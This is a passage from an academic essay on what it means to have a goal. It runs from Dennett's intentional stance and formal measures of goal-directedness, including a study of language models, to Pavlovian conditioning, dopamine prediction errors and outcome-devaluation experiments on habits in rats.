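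Rachlin's view is hard to accept because it makes Ana's present goal depend on her future. If she dies the day after opening the account, no long pattern of saving ever exists, but most of us would still say that she had been trying to save. Ryle can agree, because she had the disposition to save even if she never had time to show it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett made successful prediction the test of having a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, which would work in principle but is usually impractical. We can assume it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. Or we can take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and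 what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

Dennett saw that this account might attribute goals to too many things. We could credit a lectern with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and a belief that it is already there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that it wouldn't, and invented the desire to fit. To justify attributing a goal, the intentional stance must provide predictions that we couldn't easily make without it.

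Dennett argued that the stance would be useful even to beings who could predict every human movement from physics alone. He imagined Martians with this ability watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They foresee each motion of his fingers as he dials, but they miss a real pattern unless they also see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Ana, likewise, could pay into her account by phone, in cash or by cheque.

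The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses a related idea to separate animals from thermostats. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of stimulus, and no single physiological explanation covers exactly these cases. Describing them all as attempts to get food unifies them. A single explanation based on the thermostat's wiring already covers everything it does, so attributing a desire for warmth to it adds nothing.

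Dennett allowed the thermostat a few crude beliefs, but noted that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we add a camera that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The device would need a much more complex structure, and we could no longer easily use it to run a train. So he thought that rich, predictable behaviour puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of whatever produces it. He expected Ana's brain to be organised in a way that reflects her world, though he didn't expect to find the sentence "I want a house" stored in it. His view is therefore closer to the cognitive answer than Ryle's or Rachlin's.

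### Turning prediction into a score

If having a goal means being predictable in a certain way, we should be able to measure how far something has one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base such a measure on Dennett's idea. They use the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, we suppose that getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1. We then imagine mice that pursue this goal with varying reliability but are otherwise as random as possible:

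P(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)]

This is the same choice rule as in Lind's simulations, and β now sets how reliably the imaginary mouse goes for the cheese. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse, and compare those predictions with chance:

Score = average of [ln(probability under the goal) − ln(probability by chance)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each probability is that of what the mouse actually did, under the model or under chance. If there are several decisions, we add their scores. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which makes the imaginary mouse do so 80% of the time too. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

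| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row always runs away, and a negative β predicts this perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on such a mouse's score.

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for the goal over pure chance. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. If Ana chooses each month between saving and spending, and saves every month for a year, she scores 12 × 0.69, or about 8.3. This fits Rachlin's view that a long record is more informative than a single act. Easy goals score lower because more ways of behaving would achieve them. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, the score for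 reaching it fell.

The lectern problem returns if we are free to invent any goal. A mouse that always turns left would count as perfectly directed at turning left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define goals by outcomes, not actions, but someone still has to choose which outcomes to consider. If the mouse is seeking warmth and nobody has measured temperature, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also applies only to the circumstances in which the mouse has been acting, and a goal that predicts its behaviour well there may predict it badly elsewhere.

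A low score can also mean that the mouse is clumsy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability. They compare how well a system does with how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

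Everitt and colleagues gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and asked for the tallest possible tower of two. Each measurement of a block was inaccurate, but the models could repeat it as often as they liked. To estimate ability, the researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, perfect ones average 17 cm, and a model's measuring ability allows an average of 16.5 cm. If its towers average 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over random towers out of the 1.5 cm it was able to gain, so it scores 0.8. Without the correction for ability, it would have scored 1.2/2, or 0.6.

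The models date from spring 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead anyway. When Everitt and colleagues told another model to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them.

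The correction depends on a model trying harder on small tasks than on large ones. If it makes equally little effort on both, its measured ability will be too low and its score too high. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity effectively.

### Three arguments that behaviour is not enough

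The dental appointment example showed that we can't define a belief by behaviour without mentioning a desire. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this problem in 1957, and it applies to desires too. Suppose we say that wanting an ice cream means tending to take one when it is offered. Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that someone who wants an ice cream will take it only if she doesn't think it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke and isn't more anxious to avoid owing a favour. The problem also affects the mouse's score. A mouse that always runs from the cheese may dislike it, or it may want the cheese and be wrong about where it is.

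The usual reply is to attribute beliefs and desires together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that analytical behaviourists might translate a whole group of mental words at once. Similarly, when we take the intentional stance, we choose the combination of beliefs and desires that best predicts everything Ana does. This is a good answer for Dennett, who never promised to define "wants" in terms of bodily movements, but it helps Ryle less if we read him as offering such definitions one word at a time.

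Hilary Putnam went further by imagining "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to show it or even to admit it. We can also imagine perfect actors who show every sign of pain and feel none. If both are possible, a tendency to behave in a certain way is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. Rachlin identified pain with overt behaviour, which most people find hard to believe. But the argument is weaker against behavioural accounts of goals. Pain has a feel that might remain when all its effects on behaviour are gone. If Ana would never do anything towards buying a house, whatever her circumstances and other desires, it is hard to see in what sense she has the goal of buying one.

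Block noticed a similar gap with intelligence. An actor can convincingly fake pain, but faking intelligent conversation perfectly would seem to require intelligence. So in 1981 he described a machine that could do it without intelligence. Its programmers write out every possible hour-long conversation in which one speaker's replies are all sensible. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and gives the next reply in it. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. He didn't require that process to resemble ours, and would count Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms as intelligent.

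We could build a similar table for saving money, with an entry for every possible sequence of wages, prices and temptations. A robot that followed it would behave just as Ana would, so it would pass every behavioural test for wanting a house.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that another man whispers to him. This reply is doubtful, because we recognise the man's words as borrowed only when we know where they came from, and in the machine's case that means knowing about the table.

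Another reply is that the table would be too large to build. If the other speaker has 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table must cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. This supports Dennett's claim that anything real with such rich behaviour must have a suitable internal structure. It doesn't answer Block, who needed only to show that something could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent.

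A more modest reply separates prediction from explanation. We could predict the robot's deposits perfectly by assuming that it wants a house, so the interpretive answer is right about which description predicts best. But a search through a table produces each deposit, and we can't discover this from the behaviour alone. Someone who accepts this can still say that the robot has a goal, but not that the goal explains how the robot works.

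### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing a system's behaviour or by looking inside it. Some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues rely on odd cases. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as any other mouse and seems to be pursuing cheese perfectly. But MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives this mouse a score of zero, which is correct if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness.

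Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Ana's deposits fit saving for a house, saving for security, and trying to please her mother. We can narrow down the possibilities by changing her situation, for instance by giving her a house and seeing whether she keeps saving. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but that is true of most things scientists measure. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable with two mice, when each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

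Identifying a system's goal by looking inside it is also difficult. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse searching for cheese may represent it only as "something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and the earlier work they criticise examined the networks' activity, not their raw weights.

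They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that Dennett's view rules out objective measurement. The second conclusion contradicts Dennett, who wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is "perfectly objective". Two interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, and he thought this too would be an objective fact.

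As an alternative, Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watching how their behaviour develops as conditions change. They would look for features such as persistence without assuming any mental states. Among behaviourists, Watson would have approved of the method and Rachlin of the attention to context and time, though Skinner would also have wanted the system's history of reinforcement. But to call behaviour persistent, we have to say what the system keeps trying to do, which brings back the question of whether the mouse wants cheese or just food. A simulation also covers only the situations that someone thought to include, and a system might behave well in all of them because doing so serves some other goal. This is one reason why Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the system in *A Behavioural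 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

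## Does pairing explain the conditioned response?

Predicting that a trained dog will salivate when the metronome starts doesn't require Dennett's intentional stance. If behaviourists can explain any behaviour without goals, it should be this one. The early explanation was that if a signal and food occur together often enough, the signal comes to evoke the reaction that food already evokes. In *Pavlovian Conditioning*, the American psychologist Robert Rescorla noted that textbooks from the 1980s still gave this account. He thought almost everything in it was wrong, and his own experiments had done much to undermine it.

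### Equal pairings, unequal learning

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, varied how often shocks came without the signal. He trained 24 rats to press a lever for food, then took the lever away and exposed them to two-minute tones and brief shocks. For one group, twelve shocks fell at random in each two-hour session, so a shock was as likely in silence as during a tone. A second group had the same schedule, but without the shocks due in silence. Both groups received about the same number of shocks during tones, roughly 2.4 a session. When Rescorla returned the lever, the tone sharply reduced pressing in the second group, a standard sign of fear, but had little effect on the first. A third group, which received only 2.4 shocks a session but at random times, didn't fear the tone either.

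Rescorla then tested 80 rats, varying among them the chance of a shock in each two minutes of tone and in each two minutes of silence. When the chance was 40% in both, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 10% chance during the tone and none in silence feared the tone more, although they had experienced about a quarter as many pairings. Fear depended on the *contingency*, meaning how much the tone changed the chance of a shock.

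The psychologist Leon Kamin found that an animal may learn nothing from even a perfectly reliable signal. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments in which rats received a shock after a noise, a light or both. Kamin then tested the light alone. To measure fear, he divided the number of lever presses during the light by the total number during the light and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the light had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the light.

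| Training before the test | Ratio with the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then both together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then both together with a shock four times as strong, 8 trials | 0.14 |

The rats in the first two rows received the same eight pairings of light and shock. But those in the second row had already learned that the noise came before a shock, and they feared the light no more than rats that had never had it paired with a shock. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

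Kamin first suspected that the rats were too absorbed by the noise to notice the light. But 106 of 153 rats pressed more when the light first joined the noise than on the previous trial, which ruled this out. He concluded that an animal learns about a signal only when what follows surprises it. The stronger shock surprised the rats in the last row, so they did learn about the light.

### Turning surprise into a rule

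In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner wrote this idea as an equation. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, gives the version for two signals, A and B, that occur together before food or a shock:

ΔV_A = k (λ − V_AB)

ΔV_B = k (λ − V_AB)

V_AB = V_A + V_B

V_A and V_B are the strengths of the two signals' associations with the outcome. λ is the greatest strength that this outcome can support, and k is the learning rate. Both strengths change according to the same error, the gap between λ and their *combined* value, and blocking follows from that.

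Suppose k is 0.3, λ is 1, and A is trained alone. The first trial raises V_A by 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3, and the second by 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. Each trial leaves 70% of the gap between V_A and λ, so after n trials V_A = 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.97 after ten. If B is then presented with A, the remaining error is 0.028, so B gains 0.3 × 0.028, or about 0.008, on the first joint trial. It would have gained 0.3 if A had been untrained. Over further joint trials, A and B split the remaining 0.028 equally, so B can never gain more than about 0.014 in all. Kamin's results fit this well. A more sensitive test showed that his rats learned a little about the light on its first trial with the noise, but he detected no further learning on later trials.

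If a stronger shock raises λ to 2, the error on the first joint trial is 1.03 and B gains 0.31, so blocking disappears. The rule also explains the effect of contingency if we treat the chamber as a signal that is always present. Shocks in silence strengthen the chamber's association with shock, which then blocks learning about the tone. With enough training, the tone's strength settles at about λ times the difference between the chance of shock during the tone and the chance in silence. That is zero when both chances are 40%, and 0.1λ when they are 10% and zero.

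The best evidence for the rule is its correct prediction that a signal can lose strength even though food still follows it. Suppose a light and a sound have each come before a food pellet so often that both have a strength of 1. If they now occur together before a single pellet, their combined strength is 2 and the error is 1 − 2 = −1, so the sound should lose 0.3. Lattal and Nakajima ran this experiment on rats in 1998, and the rats became much less inclined to put their heads in the food tray when they heard the sound. A second sound that had never accompanied the light kept most of its effect.

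Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, judged that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential, and listed uses as far from conditioning as colour aftereffects and social psychology. Yet Rescorla himself called it "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". The model implies that two signals trained together always change by the same amount, and his later experiments suggested that sometimes they don't. One of Kamin's results is also a problem for the model. When he gave the rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after the first, they learned about the light. A strong shock sped up learning in untrained rats but a second shock did not, so it is hard to treat the two shocks as one strong shock with a higher λ.

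People who disagree about goals can both claim the rule as support. Behaviourists can point out that an animal's history fixes every V, and that nothing in the equations refers to wanting or trying. The rule also keeps the old idea that learning is the strengthening of associations. Cognitive psychologists can reply that the rule compares what happened with what the animal predicted, so an animal doesn't always learn the same amount from the same shock. Rescorla took the second view, describing conditioning as a way of building accurate knowledge of the world. The equations don't require this reading, since V is just a number. But V is still a state inside the animal, like the values of Lind's ravens.

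### Looking for the error in the brain

Skinner complained that nobody could observe such states. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons showed the error directly. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice it hadn't expected. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal and no longer to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate. Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern. If the juice is worth 1, the error is 1 − 0 = 1 when it arrives unexpectedly, 1 − 1 = 0 when it arrives as expected, and 0 − 1 = −1 when it is expected but doesn't arrive.

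Later experiments suggest that the error isn't only about reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned which event followed which, even when neither event was worth anything to them. The signals did not become valuable, as they should have if dopamine simply added value to whatever came before it. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured natural dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral signal came before another. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral signals and, later on, reward. This looks more like Tolman's latent learning than the stamping in of a reflex.

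In 2022 Jeong and colleagues challenged the idea that dopamine carries a prediction error. In the standard theory, an animal works forwards from a signal, estimating how much reward will follow. In their theory, it works backwards from a reward to find what tends to come before it, and dopamine conveys which events have a meaningful causal relation to the reward. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual interval between rewards, so when rewards are rare, an animal can connect a reward to an event further back.

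This led to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in 2026, which reports that the amount mice learn from each trial increases in direct proportion to the time between rewards. Sixty pairings in an hour should then teach a mouse no more than six pairings in an hour. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a fixed k of 0.02, sixty trials would bring a signal to 0.70 and six would bring it to 0.11. The result is a serious problem for any theory in which learning depends on the number of trials but not the time between them. It is less decisive against prediction errors, because a defender could let k increase with the interval, but would then need to explain why it does.

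Work that doesn't depend on Jeong's theory also shows that timing matters. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found that how much a signal narrows down the time of a reward predicts how animals behave. A tone ten seconds before food is very informative if meals are ten minutes apart, but much less informative if they are twenty seconds apart.

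In the sharpest test so far, Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards. Mice that have learned to expect a reward after an odour respond less to the odour once they also get rewards without it. This drop was larger when the extra rewards came without warning than when a second odour preceded them. That favours the forward theory, because rewards without warning raise what the mouse expects from its surroundings, and so reduce what the first odour adds. If mice instead looked back from each reward to what preceded it, the drop should be the same in both cases, because the first odour is missing before the extra rewards either way.

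*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward theory by arguing that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly the same, so the original association was protected as long as one odour or the other came before every reward. This is plausible, but experimenters need to measure how far mice confuse the odours before they can tell whether it explains the difference. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) models the same kind of experiment with temporal-difference errors, and adds that dopamine helps to drive the response itself. If so, a change in how much a mouse licks doesn't show directly what it has learned.

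The dispute is therefore still open. But both theories depend on what the animal has learned about relations between events, and neither would support the old view that pairing alone is enough.

### Sick rats and miserly raccoons

The animal's species also matters. According to a Macmillan textbook, the psychologist Gregory Kimble wrote in 1956 that almost any response could be conditioned to any stimulus the organism could perceive. Garcia and Koelling tested something close to this claim in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). Their rats drank sweet water while each lick set off a light and a noise. Some rats then received shocks and others became ill. The shocked rats later avoided water paired with the light and noise but not sweet water, and the sick rats did the reverse. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows hours later, whereas most conditioning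 requires much shorter delays.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it used too many treatments and others too few. The journals had some grounds for caution, since *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* acknowledges that the first experiment lacked important controls, which later work supplied. Garcia and his colleagues also got the same pattern with the size and taste of food pellets. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can describe the result if k is high for taste with illness and low for taste with shock, but it can't explain why k differs. Natural selection probably explains the difference, because food is more likely to cause nausea than a pain in the foot. Skinner accepted that species inherit much of their behaviour, so the result is more of a problem for Kimble's claim than for Skinner's.

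More embarrassing failures came from Keller and Marian Breland, who used operant conditioning to train animals for advertisements and shows. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species. They taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it in a box for food. When they required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". They did so eagerly for weeks, then began to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig became so slow that it took ten minutes to move four coins about six feet and didn't get enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

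Breland and Breland called this *instinctive drift*, because the animals' behaviour drifted towards the way their species normally gets food. Marian Breland recalled, in an interview published by CattleDog Publishing, that Skinner at first thought the Brelands were abandoning behaviour analysis. The failures count against a simple law of effect, since carrying the coin brought food and playing with it only delayed the food. But they are just as hard to explain if the pig carries coins because it wants to eat.

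Classical conditioning is a likely explanation. The coins regularly came before food, so they became signals for it, and the pigs treated them much as they would treat food in the ground. Pigeons similarly peck a lit disc that comes before grain, although the grain arrives whether they peck or not. Conditioning would also explain why the Brelands saw hungrier pigs root harder. If this is right, the association between coin and food was strong enough to override the action the food was supposed to reinforce.

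### Predicting food without pursuing it

In 1975 Peter Holland and Rescorla taught rats that a tone came before food, and the rats became active when they heard it. They then made the food unwanted, without playing the tone, and the rats became less active when the tone next sounded. If the tone had simply taken over the reaction to food, through a direct link to the activity, the rats would have stayed as active as before. V in the Rescorla–Wagner rule would not have changed either, because it changes only on trials when the signal occurs. The tone seems to bring to mind something about the food, and the rat's response then depends on how much it wants the food now.

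Rescorla gives further evidence that a signal brings a particular outcome to mind. He and Ruth Colwill taught rats to pull a chain for pellets and press a lever for sugar water. A signal for one of these rewards made the rats favour the action that had earned it. The response to a signal also needn't resemble the response to what follows it. Shock makes a rat jump about, but a tone that comes before shock makes it freeze. If the signal is a prod sticking into the cage, the rat tries to bury the prod.

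So the conditioned response can depend on a state that represents an outcome, and on how much the animal wants that outcome. This is part of what we mean by an internal goal, but a goal must also steer action towards the outcome. A rat that fears a tone predicts a shock, but the shock isn't its goal. Salivating doesn't bring Pavlov's dog its food, and the pig's rooting delayed the food it predicted. Hershberger's chicks kept running after a bowl that moved away from them.

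Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a rat uses error to correct its prediction about the world, whereas a thermostat uses error to bring the room to the set temperature. The rat would correct its prediction just as readily if the world were getting worse, so an animal can predict without having a goal. To find out whether it has a goal in the strict sense, researchers need an outcome that depends on what the animal does.

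## Does action follow the present value of its outcome?

Lever pressing is a suitable action to test because pellets arrive only if the rat presses. In the outcome-devaluation test, experimenters make the pellets unwanted while the rat is away from the lever, then check whether the rat presses less.

### Spoiling the food away from the lever

Experimenters usually devalue food either by letting the rat eat its fill just before the test, or by letting it eat pellets and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few such injections, the rat refuses pellets.

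Suppose every lever press has earned a pellet worth 10 to the rat. A model-free learner has stored the value 10 for pressing. A model-based learner has stored the fact that pressing produces a pellet, and also arrives at 10. Illness then lowers the pellet's worth to −2. The model-based value of pressing falls to −2 at once, while the model-free value stays at 10 until the rat presses again.

The test has to take place without food, because otherwise the model-free learner would soon update its stored value for pressing to match the food's present value. The table shows this stored value during the test, with a learning rate of 0.2.

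| Presses so far in the test | Pellets arrive, and the rat dislikes them | No pellets, and the rat dislikes them | No pellets, and the rat likes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If pressing the lever still delivers pellets, the value of pressing drops quickly for a rat that has come to dislike them, and a rat acting from habit could look as if it had a goal. If no pellets arrive, the value of pressing drops equally fast for rats that dislike them and rats that don't, so any difference between the two groups must come from what they learned away from the lever.

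*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to a brain region involved in taste weakened the effect of devaluation only when the rats got no food in the test. Without food, a rat has to remember what the food is worth because it can't find out by tasting it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free as a control. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. In a test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. This happened whether the two foods had come on separate days or had alternated within a session. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

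So the rats had learned something about which food the lever produced. Thorndike's connection between a situation and a response includes nothing about the food, so it can't explain this result by itself.

### Could a change in appetite explain it?

A behaviourist might reply that illness simply made the rats less eager to eat. Adams and Dickinson's control group largely answers this objection, because those rats had also been ill and lost their taste for a food.

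Another reply is that devaluation changes the stimuli. A rat that learned to press while hungry feels different when full. If hunger is part of the situation that triggers pressing, as Hull thought, feeding the rat should reduce pressing even if the rat doesn't expect food.

Experiments with two actions and two foods are the best check on both replies. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual design, in which a rat presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar water. The experimenters then let it have its fill of one of them and offer it the lever and the chain together, without any reward. The rat does less of the action that used to earn the food it has just had. It is just as full when it presses the lever as when it pulls the chain, so a general loss of appetite, or a change in how hunger feels, should have weakened both actions.

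Experimenters can also raise an outcome's value. When two actions earned drinks that differed only in an unimportant flavour, pairing one flavour with sugar made thirsty rats favour the action that had produced that flavour. Illness or a full stomach cannot explain this change.

The rat might still be avoiding the lever because it has become a signal for pellets. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Avoiding the pole couldn't have produced this preference, since both actions used it.

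Behaviour analysts have a better reply. They use the term *motivating operation* for an event, such as a large meal, that changes both how well something works as a reinforcer and how often the animal does the things that reinforcer has strengthened. This account fits every result so far. It implies that feeding a rat its fill of pellets temporarily weakens behaviour that pellets have reinforced, but not behaviour that sugar water has reinforced.

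But it can be true only if the rat still has some record of which food followed which action. Skinner could have called this record part of the animal's current structure, and it is also most of what Tolman meant by an expectation. Someone who knows the rat has this record can predict what the rat will do after a change in value that it has never experienced.

### Food that comes anyway

Unlike devaluation, *contingency degradation* leaves the outcome's value unchanged and removes the rat's influence over whether the outcome occurs. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance in any other second. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the chance is 5% whether or not the rat presses. The contingency, which is the difference between the two chances, falls from 5 percentage points to zero.

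Rats press less when free pellets are added, even though food still follows a press exactly as often as before. If reinforcement depended only on what comes after the response, they would have no reason to press less. A behaviourist can answer that free pellets also reinforce whatever else the rat is doing, such as waiting by the tray, and that waiting competes with pressing. But in 1998 Balleine and Dickinson gave rats free deliveries of one of the two foods they were working for, and the rats mainly cut back on the action that earned that same food. If waiting by the tray were the cause, it should have interfered with both actions.

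### Finding out that you no longer like something

Illness often doesn't lower a reward's value straight away, although the calculation with the pellets assumed that it does, wherever the rat is. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed as much as rats whose illness had come too late to spoil the sugar water. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime.

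Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*, because the animal has to learn from experience what an outcome is now worth. A change in hunger likewise had no direct effect on lever pressing until the rats had eaten the food in their new state. Similarly, a person who fell ill after eating prawns may book a table at the same restaurant and discover only when the plate arrives that prawns now disgust her.

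Rescorla got a different result. After a single illness, his rats performed the action that had earned the food paired with that illness less often, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. The equipment may explain the difference. In Balleine and Dickinson's box, the rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, so the lever was two steps away from it, while Rescorla's box had no panel.

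Balleine and colleagues tested this explanation by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. Some rats became ill immediately afterwards and others six hours later. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less, but the first just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that classical conditioning affects the action nearest the food, while actions further away depend on the value the rat has learned by experience.

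The value that guides a goal-directed action is therefore also a memory, but it is attached to the outcome. One taste of spoiled sugar water can weaken every action that the rat knows will produce it, whereas a model-free value attached to pressing affects only pressing.

This also makes the test harder to interpret, because a rat that keeps pressing may be acting from habit or may not yet have found out that it dislikes the food.

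### How an action becomes a habit

With enough practice, rats stop adjusting their actions to the present value of the outcome. In 1982, Christopher Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat.

Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the number of rewards. According to Bouton, rats that can press at any time in a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. His own group rewarded presses only during a 30-second tone, and about half the tones brought no pellet. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the pellets lost their value.

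The schedule of reward matters too, and interval schedules generally produce habits faster than ratio schedules. Suppose a rat presses a lever at random moments and doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in ten, it gets two pellets a minute instead of one. On an interval schedule where a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds on average, it gets about 1.8 a minute instead of 1.7, so it can hardly tell that pressing more makes any difference. Dickinson suggested that an action becomes a habit when the animal stops experiencing a link between how much it does and how much it gets. But Bouton points out that few experiments have tested whether this explains how habits form during long practice.

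Rats do not always begin with a goal, either. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, gave 32 rats some preliminary training and then put them on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 daily sessions. Only the rats with 16 sessions pressed less after an hour of free access to the pellets. By session 31, the same rats had stopped responding to the change in the pellets' value. The rats with two sessions were probably not pressing out of habit, because they pressed an unfamiliar lever about as often as the one they had trained on. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that these rats were still exploring.

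Other laboratories have found goal-directed pressing after less training, and Iguchi and colleagues think their albino rats may have learned slowly. The result at 31 sessions is also less secure than it looks, because those rats had already completed the whole test once. Still, the rats that failed after two sessions are a good reason not to treat every failure as evidence of a habit.

### Switching the habit off

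Brain lesions provide better evidence for two processes. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged one of two neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex in rats. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area failed the devaluation test even after short training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic area still passed it after long training. In the striatum, deeper in the brain, goal-directed action similarly depends on the dorsomedial part and habits on the dorsolateral part.

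Permanently damaging a brain region leaves it unclear whether the region is needed to form a habit or to carry it out. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, avoided this problem by silencing the dorsolateral striatum only on test days. They held each mouse's head still, a setup that would let future studies follow the same brain cells under a microscope while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink and trained on the final interval schedule for two or seven days.

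In the devaluation test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the drink it had been earning or, on another day, to the other flavour. It then had ten minutes with the lever, but pressing earned no reward. Mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning. Mice with seven days pressed about equally on both days.

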